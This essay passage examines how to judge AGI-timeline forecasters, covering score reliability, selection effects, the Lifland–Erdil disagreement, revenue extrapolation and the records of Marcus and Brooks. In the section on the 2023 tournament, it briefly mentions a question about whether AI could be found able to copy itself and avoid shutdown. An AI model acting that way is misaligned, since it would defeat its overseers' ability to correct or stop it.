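Forecasters' rankings in successive seasons of the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of about 0.4, so we can take that as the reliability of accuracy scores. Forecasts of AGI dates are unreliable too. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, yet in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070. If the reliability of dates is 0.6, a true correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and dates would be measured as about 0.2.

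A correlation of 0.2 is hard to detect in a small sample. Between 55 and 58 tournament participants gave dates for advanced AI, and in a sample that size a true correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. With the 264 people on LEAP, it would be significant about 90% of the time. The tournament's null result on risk is stronger evidence than a null result on dates would have been, because the risk analysis could include many more people.

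Tracking the same forecasters for longer would help more than adding forecasters. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological measures help predict who will forecast well when little is known about their past performance, and that past performance becomes the better predictor only as more of it accumulates. With only five benchmarks from one year, researchers could easily find no relation between accuracy and AGI dates even if skill at forecasting AI strongly affected those dates.

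A narrow range of opinion also lowers the correlation. If the AGI dates in a sample vary only a third as much as dates in general, a correlation of 0.4 falls to about 0.14, even before accounting for the measurement problems. This is probably the main weakness of the AI Digest survey. In the tournament, opinions about AI varied widely but short-range forecasts did not, which lowers the correlation in the same way.

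None of the three projects has yet produced a null result that should persuade someone who believes near-term accuracy matters. But AI Digest's result rules out the strong claim that in 2025 forecasters with the earliest AGI dates could predict benchmark progress and those with slightly later dates could not.

### If accurate forecasters agreed

Suppose LEAP finds next year that nearly all of the most accurate tenth of its forecasters expect AGI by 2035. Their agreement could come from the way they were chosen, so it might not be strong evidence for that date.

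In a hypothetical panel of 200 people, half believe AI progress is fast, so they forecast high benchmark scores and AGI in 2035. The other half believe it is slow, so they forecast low scores and AGI in 2055. None of them has any other information about AGI. After a fast year, the 20 most accurate benchmark forecasters are all people who said 2035, and after a slow year they are all people who said 2055. Either way, the top tenth agree completely on the AGI date, but they have only shown that they were right about the pace of AI progress in one year.

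A researcher could check for this by comparing forecasters who were equally optimistic on average but differed in how well they told likely results from unlikely ones. If the better forecasters at each level of optimism also gave earlier AGI dates, general optimism couldn't be the reason. It would help to include questions on which optimists tend to do badly, such as those about public opinion, and results from a year when AI moved slowly, if there is one.

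Even if good forecasters still agree after these checks, they could share the same error. The tournament's superforecasters had been selected for accuracy over several years and hundreds of questions. They had money at stake and time to discuss the question, but as a group they gave a 2.3% chance to an olympiad result that happened less than three years later.

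## Why equal accuracy can go with AGI dates decades apart

Two forecasters can predict the same benchmark scores and still give AGI dates decades apart, because they disagree about what a high score means. In that case, grading their benchmark predictions can't settle whose date to trust, however many predictions they have made.

As in the olympiad bet, a result multiplies one person's weight relative to another's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that result. In an invented example, Priya expects AGI in 2032 and Karl expects it in 2055. If both give a 40% chance that AI will reach some benchmark score by next December, the multiplier is 1 whether AI reaches it (0.4/0.4) or not (0.6/0.6). The question fairly tests how well they can forecast benchmarks, but the result gives no reason to favour either AGI date. If Priya says 60% and Karl says 20%, the odds shift threefold towards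 her (0.6/0.2) if AI reaches the score, and twofold towards him (0.8/0.4) if it doesn't.

Forecasters who disagree can also end up with equal records. Suppose AI reaches the benchmark score, and Priya gains her factor of three. On another question, whether an AI will run a small shop at a profit, she says 80% and Karl says 40%. The shop loses money, so Karl gains a factor of three (0.6/0.2) and their records are equal. But if running a shop is closer to what AGI requires than the benchmark is, Karl's success should count for more.

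### Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil

Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as forecasters whose dates differ because they disagree about benchmarks. In 2025 Lifland's median for AGI, in the sense of AI better than people at nearly everything, was about 2031. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work at about 2045. That milestone is easier than Lifland's, so the gap between their dates for the same milestone is more than 14 years. Erdil still expects AI to transform the world eventually. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* he and co-founder Tamay Besiroglu predict explosive economic growth once AI can do that.

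In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he extends the trend in METR's task time horizon until AI can do all the coding at an AI company. He then estimates how long it would take to automate the rest of AI research, and how long automated research would take to produce AGI. He thinks AGI could follow automated coding within months or a year, because each improved AI would help to build the next. If coding were automated early, he would also expect the remaining steps to go faster, since that would suggest AI needs less computing power to reach each level of ability than he had expected.

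Much of this depends on how long a task AI must manage before a company could do without programmers, on which Lifland says people "disagree wildly". It also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon will take less extra computing power and algorithmic progress than the last, which he thinks is about 90% likely. He argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, but an AI that can finish a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills for a 500-year one. He admits that this belief doesn't depend much on the data so far, so even accurate predictions of recent benchmarks would only weakly support one of the main reasons his date is early.

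His view can be tested because it implies that AI's success rate should fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long projects. Lifland said in the interview that this was perhaps not happening yet.

Erdil extrapolates revenue rather than benchmark scores because, he argues, no benchmark measures whether AI can do remote work. He estimated that remote jobs pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumed that AI would earn that much once it could do all of them. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation. His median estimate for full automation was therefore about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

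He also doubts that automated coding would lead quickly to AGI, because research is messier than coding and needs real-world data and chips for experiments, which automated programmers can't supply by themselves. He and Lifland could therefore agree about every coding benchmark for the next two years without either having a reason to move his AGI date closer to the other's.

Erdil has made other predictions that do test his view. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo that Habryka moderated, Erdil described a typical future in which AI might win olympiad gold in five years and a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. AI won the gold medal in less than two years. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $47 billion in May 2026, less than three years after the discussion. Erdil's predictions were rough and had no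 probabilities attached, but both were much too slow, and they covered the use of AI as well as its ability.

A reader who reviewed the same discussion in early 2025 thought that Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected somewhat too much progress in 2024. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs was four years away, while Erdil's was 40 years away, or about 2063. By April 2025, Erdil expected full automation of remote work about 18 years sooner than that, so his newer date already accounts for some of the faster progress.

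Lifland has also adjusted a forecast to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In 2025 his model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is his own assessment, and it is provisional because the milestone hasn't arrived.

### More impressive or more useful?

Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed people on both sides, thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates expect, but useful only as fast as people with late dates expect (quoted by Epoch AI). If so, someone with a late date could accept every benchmark result and still be right about AI in the workplace.

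Wiblin reports that in tests of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. But when Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings from the spring that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

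Revenue is the main evidence against Patel's summary. AI companies earned almost twice as much by the end of 2025 as the median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected, even though those respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fast enough to multiply by eight in a year. People were paying for something they found useful, and their spending grew faster than almost anyone had predicted.

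This matters most for Erdil, because his method depends on revenue. His preferred forecast had the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. In July, Wiblin had OpenAI and Anthropic on track to earn more than $200 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. From there, AI needs 6.6 doublings to reach $20 trillion, which take about 23 times as long as the first:

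| Time for the first doubling | Time to reach $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 23 years | 2049 |
| 6 months | 11 years | 2038 |
| 4 months (the rate in early 2026) | 8 years | 2034 |

Applying Erdil's reasoning to these figures could therefore support a date in the 2030s. He might fairly object that he used NVIDIA's revenue, and that half a year of extraordinary growth is weak evidence about the next decade. But anyone who extrapolates revenue to get a late date has to accept an earlier one when revenue grows faster.

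The café and the revenue figures are compatible because they measure different things. AI can be very valuable to a programmer who checks its work and still be unable to do a whole job alone. Most definitions of AGI require it to do whole jobs alone, so revenue can rise a long way before it shows whether a forecaster with a late date is wrong.

Surprises of this kind also tend to move everyone in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks published forecasts from researchers including Lifland and Erdil. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These revisions are a reason to expect AGI sooner, but they don't show which forecasters are more accurate.

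### An attempt to find better questions

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Half were concerned experts and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

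The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

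That 5% is an average over both possible answers, and a surprising answer could have a larger effect. In the researchers' example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The researchers count this as an informative question, but either answer would leave the sceptic far from someone who puts the risk at 20%. They point out that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably be smaller already.

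The project was about risk, not AGI dates, so the best question about dates may not close the same 5% of the gap. The two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would happen next, with the concerned group expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. Progress in many AI abilities was therefore a poor test of their disagreement, but it could still be a reasonable test of a disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

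### Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Some sceptics predict things that benchmarks leave out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, have argued for years that AI will remain unreliable and spread slowly. Their records should be judged by the same standards as those of people who expect AGI early, including exact wording, stated probabilities and a baseline to beat.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would start in a major American city before 2022, and that the first would be restricted by weather and time of day. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, only at night and in good weather. This was an excellent forecast, made when car companies were promising far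 more.

Many of Brooks's predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. Someone who predicted in 2018 that every new technology would arrive no earlier than 2100 would not yet be wrong about any that still don't exist. The interval score solves this problem by penalising wide ranges, but it needs both an earliest and a latest date, which Brooks gave for only some of his predictions.

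He also grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would have marked the prediction as unresolved. This is about as serious a flaw as the AI Futures Project dropping its old benchmark targets.

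In Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Brooks put the chance of AGI by 2200 at 50%. His correct prediction about taxis is some evidence that he understands how slowly machines become reliable enough to use in public. It is hardly evidence for 2200 over 2060, because someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have made the same prediction.

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that progress would stop, he was wrong. Wiblin found steady progress from 2022 to 2024 on an index of about 40 benchmarks, and progress two to three times as fast after that. Marcus has replied that he meant problems such as made-up facts and poor reasoning, which did persist. But the title gave no date or measure, so we can't credit him with a correct forecast under the second meaning, just as we couldn't credit an optimist for an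 undated "AGI soon".

He was more specific in March 2024, when he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, no massive advance, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to made-up facts. He was right about most of this. GPT-5 didn't appear that year, and models still made things up. But he missed the year's most important development, the first reasoning models, which came out in September. The faster progress on the index dates from then.

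Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding, while Marcus should accept at anything lower. The bet therefore doesn't show exactly how likely Marcus thinks failure is. If AI fails, his weight relative to Brundage's should grow about tenfold if he had given failure a 90% chance, but only about twofold if he had given it 20%.

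The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, mostly without human help. Many people who expect AGI in 2030 would also expect AI to fall short of that in 2027, so failure would mainly suggest that Brundage was overconfident. Success would be much more informative. AI has already made progress on one of the tasks, which is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. An OpenAI model did this with the Navier–Stokes proof.

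### Questions that would separate early dates from late ones

A forecasting question is useful here if people with early and late AGI dates would answer it differently because of their views on AGI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even the most realistic benchmarks are poor leading indicators of automation. Alternatives could come from Wiblin's list of what the two sides disagree about: how many skills AI needs to do AI research alone, whether current models lack some crucial ability, whether training on checkable tasks also improves AI at messy ones, and how much a shortage of chips would hold back automated research.

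Long projects that AI does unaided would test several of these at once, but only if the projects are messy. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the results were cheap and easy to check. Erdil could accept that forecast without changing his date. If an AI ran a shop at a profit for a full year, he would find that harder to dismiss, and Wiblin said such a result would be a very big update.

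Questions about adoption would test whether AI is useful outside demonstrations. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends data on usage and economic impact because they are generally more meaningful than benchmark scores, but warns that they are harder to measure and arrive later. The questions also have to specify unsupervised work, because people on both sides will now give high answers if asked only how many companies pay for AI.

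The most direct test of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil is how much AI speeds up AI research. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. Lifland's group derived a speed-up of about 1.7 times from METR's estimate. That is far below Erdil's threshold, and he could say he would expect a modest speed-up before a shortage of chips began to matter. They could test their disagreement sooner by each giving a probability of a threefold or fivefold speed-up by 2028.

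The trouble is that the most telling results may come only shortly before AGI. In the 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AGI arrives in the third quarter of 2026, and all three forecasters said how likely they would think AGI by 2027 if each stage came true:

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Better model, early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
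| Popular general-purpose agent, late 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Larger model and better agent, early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, late 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all AI research at its company, early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |

After two years of rapid progress, Erdil would have been at 30%. The final stage would multiply his odds by 44, but in the scenario it comes only about six months before AGI. He added that he might not change his mind at all if AI could do the research but not the other work of running an AI company. The same stage would only double Kokotajlo's odds, because he would already have been nearly certain.

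Outsiders might learn of such a result even later. Redwood Research points out that people relying on public evidence could be slow to tell whether AI has automated research, especially if companies keep their most powerful models to themselves. METR could produce its estimate only because Anthropic gave it access.

Earlier questions can still help, though each is weaker. Erdil's answers imply that a popular general-purpose agent by late 2024 would have doubled his odds, and that millions of people treating AI as a coworker a year later would have more than doubled them again. But these stages were loosely worded, and one of the three forecasters warned at the time that it would be hard to decide whether they had happened. If each stage had come with a written threshold, a deadline and a named judge, people could have used the scenario to compare the three forecasters years before its most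 decisive test.
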